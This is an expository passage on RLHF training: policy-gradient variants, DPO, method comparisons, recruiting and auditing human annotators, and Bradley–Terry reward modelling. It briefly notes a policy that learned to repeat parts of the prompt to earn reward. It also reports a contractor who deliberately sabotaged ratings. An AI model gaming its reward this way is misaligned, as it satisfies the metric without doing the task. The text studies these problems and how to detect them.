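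A much cruder method is to give words near the end more of the credit. In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) multiplied the reward by 0.95 for every token between a word and the end of the response, so a word 20 tokens from the end got 36% of it. They used PPO to train GPT-2 to continue film reviews in a positive tone. With this discount, the continuations had a perplexity of 33.8 under a separate language model, against 41.0 without it, meaning they read more like ordinary text. They scored slightly lower for positive tone, at 0.60 against 0.65. The discount evidently steadied the training, but it gives the least credit to the first word, which can make the main claim, as in "No, probably".

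Another way is to measure the credit by experiment. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) had their translation model finish a sentence several times from the same point and averaged the scores. This doesn't depend on a second network's predictions, but ten completions at each position of a 500-token response would require 5,000 partial responses.

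Researchers have also tried to extract token rewards from existing models. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides the final score among the tokens using the reward model's attention weights, which roughly measure how much each token contributes to the score. *DPO Meets PPO* takes its token rewards from a policy trained with direct preference optimisation. An experiment by Swamy and colleagues suggests that rewards of this second type can be less reliable. They trained some reward models to give one score to the whole response and others to add up a term for each token. The models that added up token terms were less accurate on comparisons held back from training.

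### Copying the best sample

Developers can also have the policy write several responses, keep the one with the highest reward, and apply ordinary next-token training to it, as in reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT). With the four answers above, they would train the policy on "No, probably" and discard the other three. This method is easy to set up because it reuses the code for supervised fine-tuning.

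But RAFT always trains the policy to copy one of the samples. If all four were "Yes, certainly", RAFT would make that answer more likely, whereas RLOO would leave the policy unchanged because all four advantages would be zero. RAFT also relies on the reward model to rank the right response first. When Ahmadian and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, with a standard deviation of 3 or 5 points, RAFT's results worsened far more than RLOO's.

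### Learning directly from comparisons

Besides doing without a reward model, direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no new responses during training. It starts from the formula for the optimal policy, solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z

Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when annotators compare two of them. What remains acts as an implied reward, which a program can calculate from the policy's own probabilities. If y⁺ is the response the annotator preferred and y⁻ the other one, the loss is

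−log σ(β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the difference in implied reward into a probability between 0 and 1. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, derive the gradient for a more general loss. For DPO, it raises the preferred response and lowers the other, with a weight that shrinks as the policy comes to agree with the annotator.

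Suppose an annotator prefers "No, probably" to "Yes, certainly". At the start, the implied rewards are equal, so the weight is 0.5. With a β of 1, the push on "No" is 0.5 × (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.5, in the same direction as the policy gradient's. At the optimum, the implied rewards differ by 2 and the weight is 0.12. Because the weight never reaches zero, DPO keeps pushing the two answers apart past the optimum if every annotator makes the same choice. If a few annotators chose the other answer, their choices would push in the opposite direction.

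DPO is most attractive when responses are expensive to produce. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes using it to train research agents, for which reinforcement learning would require many expensive attempts at each task. The developers collected a model's attempts only once, before training, with several attempts per task. They paired the two best with the two worst, which gave about 21,000 comparisons.

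### How the methods compare

Ahmadian and colleagues tested these methods on summaries and dialogue, using Pythia and Llama base models with about 7 billion parameters each. GPT-4, used in place of human judges, compared each policy's responses with the original ones in the data. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each policy won.

| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
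|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RAFT, four samples | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| REINFORCE, running-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

RLOO did best throughout, and even plain REINFORCE beat PPO. But the Llama policy trained with PPO wrote dialogue responses averaging only 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for RLOO and 104.4 for DPO. Its training had probably gone wrong in a way that better settings might have fixed, so the 32-point gap is weak evidence of how PPO performs at its best.

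RAFT came within two points of RLOO on dialogue, which suggests that training the model away from the poorer answers added little there. But with only two samples per prompt, when the better answer is often still a poor one to copy, RLOO led by 9.9 points on the Pythia dialogue model.

### Whether the reward matters

Five years earlier, Choshen and colleagues had raised a more basic doubt about whether gains from REINFORCE come from the reward. They trained a German-to-English translator with REINFORCE, and its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a constant reward of 1 for every token, the score rose almost as much, to 30.72.

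A constant reward gives an average push of zero, but individual pushes still move the policy. In the example, a reward of 1 without a baseline pushes towards "Yes" in 60% of samples and towards "No" in the other 40%. After a chance run of "Yes", the policy writes "Yes" more often, so fewer samples push it back towards "No". Choshen and colleagues found that the most probable tokens tended to gain probability regardless of the reward, and suspected that this effect alone accounted for much of the improvement in BLEU.

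They also simulated choosing a single token from a vocabulary of 30,715. The reward was 2 for the best token, 1 for the ten that were initially most likely, and 0 for all others. Within 100,000 updates, the best token became the most likely only if it had started as the second most likely. When their real translation model's first choice was wrong, the right token ranked fourth or lower about half the time. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, gave a similarly pessimistic assessment of using reinforcement learning to improve strong translation systems.

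Kiegeland and Kreutzer replied that a translation model can learn little from rewards on text it has already been trained on. Their own gains in that setting were also no more than about half a BLEU point. But when they used rewards to adapt a model trained on one collection of texts to another, REINFORCE raised BLEU from 20.35 to 22.62, or to 24.53 with a running-average baseline, while a constant reward added 0.1 at most. Rewards therefore mattered when they contained information the model lacked. RLHF should usually resemble this second case, since the annotators' preferences are new to the base model. Next-token training on human translations from the new collection reached 29.38, however, so training on good examples, where they exist, can work better than using rewards.

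### Whether it beats copying good examples

Ramamurthy and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on seven language tasks, including summarising news, describing tables and holding a conversation. They used small models, with 117 million parameters for film reviews and 220 million for the other tasks. Supervised training followed by reinforcement learning gave the best automatic scores on every task except conversation. Reinforcement learning alone did poorly on tasks where the model started out weak. For example, when the task was to write a sentence using a given set of words, the policy learned to repeat parts of the prompt.

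Most of the rewards in this study were automatic scores, and the researchers judged the results partly by similar scores, which favours reinforcement learning. They therefore also asked people to rate the output on five of the tasks. On two of these, adding PPO to supervised training improved the automatic scores, but the raters preferred the model trained without PPO.

The film-review experiment also compared two ways of using an annotation budget. People can label reviews as positive or negative, which gives a reward, or write positive reviews for the model to copy. Reinforcement learning on the labels did better than supervised training on five times as many examples. Labelling a review is also quicker than writing one, so the saving in annotators' time would be more than fivefold.

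However, the two stages can interfere with each other. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several versions of the supervised stage. For Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, the version with the best scores before reinforcement learning had the worst after it. A developer who chooses a starting policy by its test scores may therefore end up with a worse final model.

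### Whether sampling new responses is worth the cost

Swamy and colleagues came closest to the fair test of LeCun's view. They trained two groups of Pythia models to summarise, starting from the same supervised model and using the same human comparisons. They trained one group directly on the comparisons with DPO. For the other group, they first trained a reward model on the comparisons. The policy then wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and DPO used the best and the worst as a new comparison. Because both groups used the same loss, the test measures the value of new responses and a reward model, but doesn't compare DPO with a policy gradient.

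Swamy and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, both routes lead to the same policy, so the additional steps gain nothing. The reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and neither can the responses it ranks. In practice, the policies trained on new responses had win rates 10 to 12 points higher, with GPT-4o as the judge.

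The researchers tested several explanations. The benefit did not seem to come just from having more samples, since nearly tripling the number of prompts made almost no difference. They favour an explanation that resembles Karpathy's point that judging is easier than writing. On this view, a reward model can learn a fairly simple standard from limited data, and training then only has to find a policy that meets it, whereas DPO has to learn how to write from the same data. As evidence, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the policy's size.

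If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when writing is as easy as judging. Swamy and colleagues tried two-word summaries, much like the answers about the shop, and the gain from new responses shrank to about one point at most. They also tried measuring quality by ROUGE score and found no gain. Calculating that score requires knowing the reference summary, and anyone who knows it can write it out, so judging is no easier than writing. Both results match the explanation's predictions, but GPT-4o supplied the comparisons for the two-word summaries, so these tests differed from the main one in more than difficulty.

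Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap in dialogue. They used a large reward model in place of human annotators to label the data and judge the results. DPO on the original comparisons won 63.3% of the time on average and took 0.92 hours to train. Three rounds of new responses, ranked by a separate reward model, raised the win rate to 72.7% but took 2.67 hours. The researchers then trained the separate reward model but sampled no new responses, and had DPO learn from the model's estimated probabilities as well as the original labels. This won 68.0% of the time and took 1.55 hours, achieving about half of the gain without any sampling.

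They also found a reason why a separate reward model might learn preferences better. When they reversed labels at random, a policy trained with DPO could memorise all the false labels, while the separate reward model stayed at chance.

That resistance has limits. With 30% of the labels reversed, the three rounds of new responses still did better than DPO, winning 54.4% compared with 49.1%. With 45% reversed, they won only 11.3%, compared with 37.6% for DPO. The reward model had learned little from the nearly random labels, and each round used its mistaken rankings as if they were correct. So generating new responses is worthwhile only if the original judgments are consistent enough for a reward model to learn from.

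## Recruiting, instructing and checking the annotators

Annotators' judgments can be consistent and still miss what the developers wanted. In Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 work, annotators preferred summaries that copied passages from the source text, and the model learned to copy. The annotators rated its summaries highly, but the researchers thought them fairly poor.

Stiennon and colleagues took up summarisation at OpenAI the following year and supervised their annotators much more closely. They began by comparing many summaries themselves. They then hired a few annotators, discussed disagreements with them, and drafted instructions for a larger group. They recruited through Upwork, a freelancing site, and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. During paid training, the recruits judged a shared set of summaries, and for some of these they immediately saw which summary the researchers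 had chosen and why. The researchers kept the people who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough, then answered their questions in a shared chat room, held office hours, and sometimes discussed disagreements over video calls.

The annotators ended up agreeing with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. This is better evidence that the supervision worked than the improved summaries are, because the researchers also used larger models and changed how they gathered the judgments, which could also have improved the summaries.

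### What annotators are there to do

Training annotators to agree with the researchers makes sense if the researchers' judgment is the standard. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) calls this role "extension", in which annotators apply the designers' preferences to responses the designers have no time to judge. Annotators can also supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority, so that their decision counts because of whom they represent, as a legislature's vote does.

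Suppose ten annotators compare "No, probably" with "No, certainly" as answers about the shop, and seven prefer "No, probably". The table applies Coyne's distinctions to this case.

| Role | Whom to hire | What to ask | How to treat the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Which answer fits our policy? | Correct them, and remove them if they keep disagreeing |
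| Evidence about a fact | People who know the shop | Given what you know, which answer is accurate? | Follow the majority, which is more likely to be right |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know its views well | Which answer would most customers prefer? | Record a split of 70% to 30% |
| Authority | A random, representative group | How should the system answer when it is unsure? | Count their votes and keep them in the pool |

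The majority may be wrong even on a question of fact, for example if only one of the three annotators has read the notice on the shop's door. A developer who wants factual evidence should therefore also ask annotators for their reasons.

Coyne finds examples of all three roles in published work. He classes InstructGPT as extension because its developers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". His main example of evidence is a 2022 Anthropic project in which Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. For authority, he cites Gordon and colleagues' jury learning, which lets a developer choose which groups of annotators determine a prediction, and in what proportions.

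Coyne recommends choosing the role separately for each quality. Annotators would give factual evidence on whether a medication dose is correct, and evidence of community standards on whether a phrase is offensive. Designers could settle the model's tone, since it's their product, but a representative group would decide whether the model should take sides on a political controversy. This would require several annotation projects instead of one. Someone would also have to decide how much each project's results should count in the final reward, a problem Coyne acknowledges but doesn't solve.

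Authority would be the hardest role to create. People who happen to be available on a freelancing site don't represent the public, and the company would have to accept the annotators' decisions even when it disagreed. Coyne warns that a company could present its annotators as independent while still overruling or removing dissenters. It would then appear to share responsibility for the model's behaviour with the annotators while keeping nearly all the control.

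### A small team or thousands of people

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. On average, each contractor ranked responses to more than 800 training prompts. That is enough work for annotators to learn from corrections and for researchers to notice an individual's habits. But it also gives each annotator a lot of influence, since each supplies about 2.5% of the labels on average.

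*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a far larger pool of more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions, who contributed to an open dataset for the chipmaker NVIDIA. The first dataset in the series, *HelpSteer* (2023), came from about 200 people in the United States. The new one keeps three judgments on each of 40,476 pairs of responses, an average of only about 19 per annotator.

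Wang and colleagues needed more people mainly because they wanted specialists. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science and mathematics, work experience in software engineering to judge code, and fluency to judge responses in other languages. The data covers 14 programming languages and 13 natural languages, more than a team of 40 could easily handle. As models take on harder tasks, generalists are less able to tell a correct response from one that only looks correct. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists in 2025 despite having the strongest models. These companies evidently valued specialists' judgments, but their hiring doesn't show how much those judgments improve a model.

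Specialisation also changes which countries the annotators come from. People in the United States made up 57% of the annotators for general prompts but only 25% of those for code, where 20% were in India and 15% in Egypt. A reward model trained on the whole dataset therefore learns about code from a different mix of countries than it does about general prompts.

Developers working at this scale usually rely on outside companies to manage the annotators, and the companies' methods can affect the data. Scale AI managed the annotators for general prompts, science and code, and their final scores clustered around one response being "better" than the other. Another company, Translated, managed the annotators for other languages, and their scores clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect that the companies had trained annotators to give stronger or weaker judgments, but the prompts in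 other languages may instead have been easier, so that the responses differed less.

OpenAI now uses far more people than it did for InstructGPT. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) reports for the news site 404 Media that hundreds of contractors on one OpenAI project read real ChatGPT conversations and rate possible replies. According to an internal document he describes in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), some of the company's projects involve more than 10,000 contractors. Some contractors check the others' work, which researchers did themselves in Stiennon and colleagues' project.

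### Screening

InstructGPT's prompts came from real users and sometimes contained hateful, sexual or political material, so Ouyang and colleagues wanted annotators who would notice it. They tested candidates in four ways:

- Candidates flagged sensitive content in prompts and responses, and the researchers compared these flags with their own.
- Candidates ranked several responses to the same prompt, and the researchers again measured agreement.
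- Candidates wrote responses to sensitive prompts, which the researchers rated from 1 to 7.
- Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech.

The researchers looked for about 75% agreement on the flags and rankings and an average score of 6 for the written responses. They used their judgment to make the final choice from anonymized records. They asked about cultural groups instead of selecting people by background, which the law did not allow.

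Treating the cutoffs as approximate was sensible, because a short test is unreliable. On a test of 20 comparisons, for example, a candidate who would agree with the researchers 80% of the time in the long run would score below 75% about one time in five.

Ouyang and colleagues also hired a separate group through the same companies without screening them. These annotators preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened group did, and agreed with each other slightly more often than the screened annotators did. Screening therefore seems to have made little difference to ordinary preferences. It may have mattered more for sensitive material, but annotators found such content in only about 7% of the prompts used to train the reward model.

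Coyne argues that these tests worked against each other. Agreement with the researchers matters if annotators are meant to extend the researchers' judgment, while knowledge of what offends different groups matters if they are meant to supply evidence the researchers lack. But he also allows that designers may want annotators to follow a community's standards. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they wanted annotators sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups, so the tests can be seen as serving a single aim. They would conflict when a candidate correctly flagged an insult that the researchers had missed, because the flag would lower the candidate's agreement score.

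According to Coyne, Bai and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing crowdworkers whose conversations with the model were sophisticated and varied. They did not filter workers by agreement, though they banned a few whose work was very poor. They hoped that varied judgments from many people would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked set.

### Written instructions

Instructions can set strict rules or leave more to the annotator, and most projects do some of both. Stiennon and colleagues listed six qualities of a good summary, from capturing the essence of the post down to matching its style. Qualities higher on the list counted for more, but the researchers gave no formula and told annotators they would learn to weigh the qualities through practice and feedback. The rules for the separate accuracy rating were much stricter. A summary that added even a small detail that was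 not in the post could score no more than 5 out of 7.

Under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, annotators rate each response on five scales, including correctness, clarity and overall helpfulness, and tick boxes for particular faults, such as being out of date as of July 2024. If someone asks how many times Spain has won the European football championship, the answer "three" is marked out of date, because Spain won again that month. However, the response loses no points for correctness if it says that the figure was true as of an earlier date. A rule like this lets thousands of annotators treat the same case alike without asking anyone.

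Strict rules are less useful when two good qualities conflict. For their final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues told annotators that being truthful and harmless usually mattered more than being helpful. Annotators could put helpfulness first if one response was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medical advice. They had to decide for themselves what counted as "much" and "slightly". For borderline cases, the researchers suggested that annotators ask themselves which response they would rather get from a customer assistant.

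Coyne objects instead that such instructions leave unclear whose standard applies. An annotator deciding whether a response is harmless could follow the company's policy, public opinion or personal conviction. If annotators choose different standards, the labels mix answers to several questions. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why annotators so often disagree. He offers no experiment to test the idea, but an easy one would be to give two groups the same responses and tell only one group whose standard to use.

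Changes to the guidelines can mix standards in the same way. The InstructGPT instructions changed during the project as the researchers corrected confusing passages and worked out what they wanted to measure. At first they asked annotators whether a response was potentially harmful, but this required too much guessing about how people would use the text, so they replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the response contained violent content or denigrated a protected group. They also had annotators put helpfulness to the user first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

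Suppose the first version of a developer's guidelines favours direct answers, and 80 of 100 annotators choose "No, certainly" over "No, probably". A revision then warns against overconfidence, and 80 of the next 100 choose "No, probably". If the developer pools the two batches, each answer wins 100 times, so the reward model learns to score them equally and the policy learns nothing about how confident to sound. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) mentions labelling the data again under updated guidelines as one remedy for poor data. To relabel only the data collected under the old version, the developer needs a record of which version each annotator followed.

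### The rating screen

The annotation interface determines what annotators read first and which answers they can give. Stiennon and colleagues built a website that first showed each summary without the original post. Annotators wrote down what they took the summary to mean, then read the post and compared summaries. This revealed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post might have missed. For example, if an assistant is asked whether a shop opens on Sundays and answers "No, probably", it could mean that the shop closes on most Sundays or that the assistant doesn't know.

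Contractors on Project Lily also have to summarise what they think a real user is asking for in a prompt before they rate and critique a set of responses. The summary can show whether a low rating came from a poor response or from a misread request. Misreading is a risk because, as Ouyang and colleagues noted, the annotator usually isn't the person who wrote the prompt.

More context would help annotators understand the request, but it also reveals more about the user. Cox reports that the Project Lily screen sometimes shows a summary of the user's past ChatGPT activity, and in some cases where the user may live. Contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI uses a model to remove personal details from conversations, though the company acknowledges that the model misses some. Contractors can see such conversations because, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using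 AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, consumer accounts contribute to training unless the user opts out. Anthropic also has people review real conversations, but only from users who have turned on a setting that allows this, according to Point.md's *OpenAI angajează contractori pentru a citi conversațiile reale ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT*.

Projects also differ in the kinds of answers annotators can give. InstructGPT's annotators rated each response from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it, and then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. Ranking nine responses produces 36 pairwise comparisons from one reading of the prompt. The researchers encouraged annotators to give tied ranks to responses that were about equally good.

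HelpSteer3's annotators saw only two responses and had to say that one was slightly better, better or much better, or that neither was valid. They couldn't declare a tie, so an annotator would have to choose between "Yes, probably" and "No, certainly", even though each earns one point under the rule used for the shop. If two people lean slightly one way and a third leans slightly the other way, the average rounds to zero. Wang and colleagues left pairs with a score of zero out of reward-model training, so such a forced choice would do little harm.

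### Audits

Stiennon and colleagues sent most comparisons to only one annotator each, but 10% to 20% of each person's questions came from a shared pool. The researchers used the shared questions to estimate agreement, and they could show annotators where they disagreed to help them improve. They also watched for drift, meaning gradual changes in the annotators' standards. Most batches included comparisons between human-written summaries and summaries from the same supervised model. Because the sources stayed the same, if annotators began to prefer one kind more often, their standards had probably changed. The preference stayed roughly constant.

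An audit can also show that the annotators were right. When Stiennon and colleagues moved from Reddit posts to news articles, annotators preferred the first three sentences of an article to the reference summary from the news site. This surprised the researchers, who checked 143 comparisons and looked closely at the 20 in which annotators most strongly preferred the opening sentences. In 13 of these, the reference summary left out a key point, and in 10 it included information that wasn't in the article. Treating the reference summaries as correct answers would have penalized annotators for noticing these faults.

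For *HelpSteer*, at least two people reviewed every annotation. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues had three to five people judge each pair independently and kept the three judgments that agreed most closely. They dropped the pair if even these three were more than two steps apart on the scale, or if anyone had called both responses invalid. This removes many careless labels, but it also removes prompts on which careful people disagree. Removing those prompts is reasonable when annotators are applying the designers' judgment to more examples, but it discards relevant information when the aim is to learn what a community thinks.

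Removing annotators can change the data as much as removing prompts. Stiennon and colleagues dismissed their lowest-performing annotators, but leaving out the labels of annotators with poor agreement did not make the reward model more accurate. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, however, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that excluding highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They also found that these annotators' errors leaned in one direction, which may explain the difference, since scattered errors in judging summaries would tend to cancel out. The reversed verdicts aren't necessarily better, so this result doesn't show that removing annotators helps.

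### Annotators who use AI

Developers now also remove annotators for using a chatbot to do the work. Two of the contractors Cox interviewed said people had lost their places on OpenAI projects for this. One called it the surest way to get dismissed quickly and said many people in a group of thousands had been caught. Another contractor admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter about the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which supplies contractors for OpenAI's projects, told Cox that its contracts forbid using language models and that it removes anyone it confirms has used one.

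Whether annotators' use of chatbots spoils the labels depends on what the annotators are there to do. A chatbot that agreed with the designers would be an acceptable and cheaper substitute for annotators hired to extend the designers' judgment. But if the annotators are supposed to represent the public, a chatbot's answer is worthless even when it matches the majority. In either case, the developer has paid for human judgment and unknowingly received the output of a model, perhaps one with the faults the annotators were hired to correct.

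Contractors who check other people's work look for repetitive wording, many dashes and very fast completion as signs of AI use. An internal document forbids them to use AI detectors, which it calls unreliable, and tells them not to explain to anyone why they suspect AI, because people who knew the signs could hide them. Stiennon and colleagues, by contrast, showed annotators their disagreements so that they could improve. Secrecy makes cheating harder, but someone who naturally uses many dashes then can't easily answer the accusation.

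When annotators only choose between two responses, they produce no writing to inspect. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose a check for this case in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. The developer has a chatbot answer the annotators' questions, then selects a group of questions to which the chatbot gave the same answer. Among these, the check measures how often an annotator and a colleague agree on the same question, then subtracts how often the annotator's answer to one question matches the colleague's answer to a different one.

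Suppose the chatbot chose the first response in every comparison in a group, but careful readers prefer the second response in three out of ten. Two careful annotators who always agree match 100% of the time on the same comparison and 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time on two different ones. Their score is the difference, 0.42. An annotator who copies the chatbot always chooses the first response, which matches a careful colleague's choice 70% of the time whether the comparisons are the same or different, so the score is zero.

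The method was good at finding simulated cheats in two sets of real human labels. It works best against people who copy the chatbot or answer at random on some of the questions. It may miss someone who forms an honest opinion and then combines it with the chatbot's. It also gives a low score to an honest person whose views are unrelated to everyone else's, so a developer who wants dissenting opinions shouldn't dismiss people on this score alone.

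### Deliberately bad ratings

A fourth contractor, who had trained models for several AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst response on purpose to sabotage the training, and at other times paid no attention and chose at random. The contractor doubted this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating prompts too.

For a large pool, the arithmetic mostly supports that doubt. Suppose careful annotators choose "No, probably" over "Yes, certainly" 90% of the time. If one annotator in 20 chooses at random, the overall share falls to 88%. If that person instead always chooses the answer that seems worse, it falls to 86%. Sabotage lowers the share about twice as much as inattention, but a large majority still choose "No, probably". Zhang, Zhou and Cai's result with 30% of the labels reversed also supports the doubt.

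A saboteur has much more influence when only a few people judge each pair. A majority of three careful annotators would choose "No, probably" 97% of the time, but this falls to 83% if one is a saboteur. Specialist subjects are more vulnerable to sabotage because fewer people are qualified to judge them.

Consistent sabotage is easy to detect. On 20 audit questions of this difficulty, a careful annotator would give the expected answer about 18 times, someone choosing at random about 10 times, and a saboteur about twice. But the contractor who spoke to Cox chose the worst response only some of the time, so their score would be closer to that of an honest annotator who was tired or struggling with the task. An annotator who copied a good chatbot might score as well as the careful one.

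### Pay, time and working conditions

How a company pays annotators affects how carefully they read. In HelpSteer3, the conversation and the two responses together average about 6,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 words, which takes four or five minutes to read. Under the guidelines, annotators also write at least 50 words on the helpfulness of each response and a short reason for their final preference. An annotator who earned a fixed amount per task would earn more per hour by skimming.

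Stiennon and colleagues paid by the hour rather than by the comparison, which removes the incentive to rush. They still required a minimum speed during training, so annotators were under some pressure to keep up. On OpenAI's recent projects, contractors who finish very quickly can be suspected of using AI, which gives them a reason not to work too fast.

Annotators' accounts of the work vary. Ouyang and colleagues sent their contractors a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 replied, fewer than half the team. About three-quarters of the respondents were under 35, and 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Most enjoyed the work, thought the pay fair and appreciated the researchers' help, though some found the task repetitive. The people least happy with the job may have been the least likely to reply. The contractor who showed Cox the termination letter described feeling "no joy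 in the work".

Wang and colleagues' HelpSteer3 paper describes the companies' policies but doesn't report wages. Scale AI sets pay according to the project, the skills it requires and the local cost of living, and has a hotline for anonymous complaints. Translated says its active annotators earn at least their local minimum wage, and it limits new sign-ups so that people spend less unpaid time looking for work. Under policies like these, annotators in different countries can earn very different amounts for the same judgment.

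Pay on Project Lily seems to be much higher, at least for some. Point.md reports that Mercor organises the work through a recruitment firm, Crossing Hurdles, and that one reviewer in North America earns more than $50 an hour. One reviewer's wage is weak evidence of what contractors earn elsewhere.

Workers in Kenya labelled toxic text for OpenAI to train a filter to recognise it, whereas comparison annotators choose between responses to all sorts of requests. Wang and colleagues removed potentially unsafe prompts and responses before annotators saw them. But the two kinds of work can overlap, since some of InstructGPT's annotators also rated the toxicity of text that the models wrote after rude, violent or sexual openings.

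## Turning annotators' comparisons into a reward

Annotators' comparisons give the developer a list of choices, such as "annotator 12 preferred the second response to this prompt". These choices are used to train a reward model, which can score any response the policy writes. Researchers usually start from a language model, replace the part that gives each token a probability with one that gives the whole text a single score, and train the resulting model to score the chosen responses above the rejected ones.

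### Comparisons, ratings and written reasons

Ziegler and colleagues switched from asking annotators for numbers to asking for comparisons after finding in early experiments that people struggled to make fine numerical distinctions consistently. Their tests on artificial tasks also suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as exact numbers.

Scores from different people are also hard to combine. In the experiments on aesthetic judgment in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators either scored items from 1 to 5 or chose between two items. The harshest annotator's average score was 2.30 and the most generous annotator's was 3.65, so a 3 was above average for one and below average for the other. Choosing between two items avoids this problem because a harsh annotator is harsh on both. Each annotator's ranking was also somewhat closer to the group's when it came from comparisons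 (correlations of 0.78 to 0.92) than when it came from scores (0.71 to 0.87).

Ratings are better than comparisons when the developer needs to know whether a response is good at all, since someone comparing two bad answers still has to prefer one. Stiennon and colleagues trained on comparisons but also had annotators rate the finished models' summaries from 1 to 7. Their largest policy got the top mark 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the human-written reference summaries. A win rate would have shown that the policy was better, but not that more than half of its summaries fell short of the top mark.

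Ratings and comparisons can also contradict each other. Ghafouri and colleagues cite psychological experiments in which people chose A over B but rated B higher. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) provides 31,250 annotations that include both ratings and comparisons of responses to open-ended requests, so researchers can check how often this happens with language models.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) objects that a comparison doesn't record why the annotator chose a response, how strong the preference was, or whether it reflected personal taste or a view of the public good. Options such as "much better" capture some of the preference's strength. A written reason can show whether someone rejected "No, certainly" because the shop was open or because the answer sounded blunt, and a developer would fix those two problems differently. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*,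 Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected explanations for 44% of their 233,319 comparisons. But explanations take time to write, and the usual loss for training a reward model uses only the choice.

### The Bradley–Terry model

That loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians proposed in 1952. It gives the chance that someone prefers response A to response B as

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

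where r is the reward and σ is the logistic function introduced earlier with DPO. Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance. In the shop example, "No, probably" earns 2 points and "No, certainly" earns 1. The gap is 1, so the model predicts that 73% of annotators will choose "No, probably".

Training works in the other direction, from choices to rewards. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss is

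−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

DPO's loss has the same form, with the policy's implied reward in place of the reward model's score. Suppose 73 of 100 annotators prefer A, and let d be the reward gap in A's favour. The average loss is

−0.73 log σ(d) − 0.27 log σ(−d)

This is 0.69 at a gap of 0, 0.58 at a gap of 1 and 0.86 at a gap of 3. An exaggerated gap costs more than no gap at all, because the 27 people who chose B then count heavily against it. The slope of the loss is σ(d) − 0.73, so the minimum comes where the predicted share equals the real one:

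d = log(0.73/0.27) = 0.99

If all 100 annotators preferred A, the loss would keep pushing the two scores apart, as DPO's loss does. The same happens when only one person has judged a pair. Ziegler and colleagues therefore trained on their data for only one pass, so that the network would not memorise individual choices.

Their annotators picked the best of four responses, which requires a slightly more general formula. The chance of choosing a response is exp(r) for that response divided by the sum of exp(r) over all four. With the rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 2 from the shop example, 53% of annotators would choose "No, probably". With two options, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

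The model assumes that every response has a position on a single scale. If 73% of annotators prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, each gap is about 1, so the gap between A and C is about 2, and 88% should prefer A to C. Real annotators may not follow this pattern. Someone might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for tone, and C to A for length. Giving each response one score can't reproduce this cycle.

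### When two groups disagree

A gap of about 1 is easy to interpret if the 100 annotators are alike and each leans moderately towards A. But suppose that 60% of the pool likes hedged answers and chooses "No, probably" over "No, certainly" nine times in ten, while the other 40% likes confident answers and chooses "No, certainly" nine times in ten. The overall share for the hedged answer is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

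and the fitted gap is log(0.58/0.42), or only 0.32. Fitted separately, the groups would have gaps of 2.20 and −2.20. The pooled reward records two strong, opposed views as one weak one.

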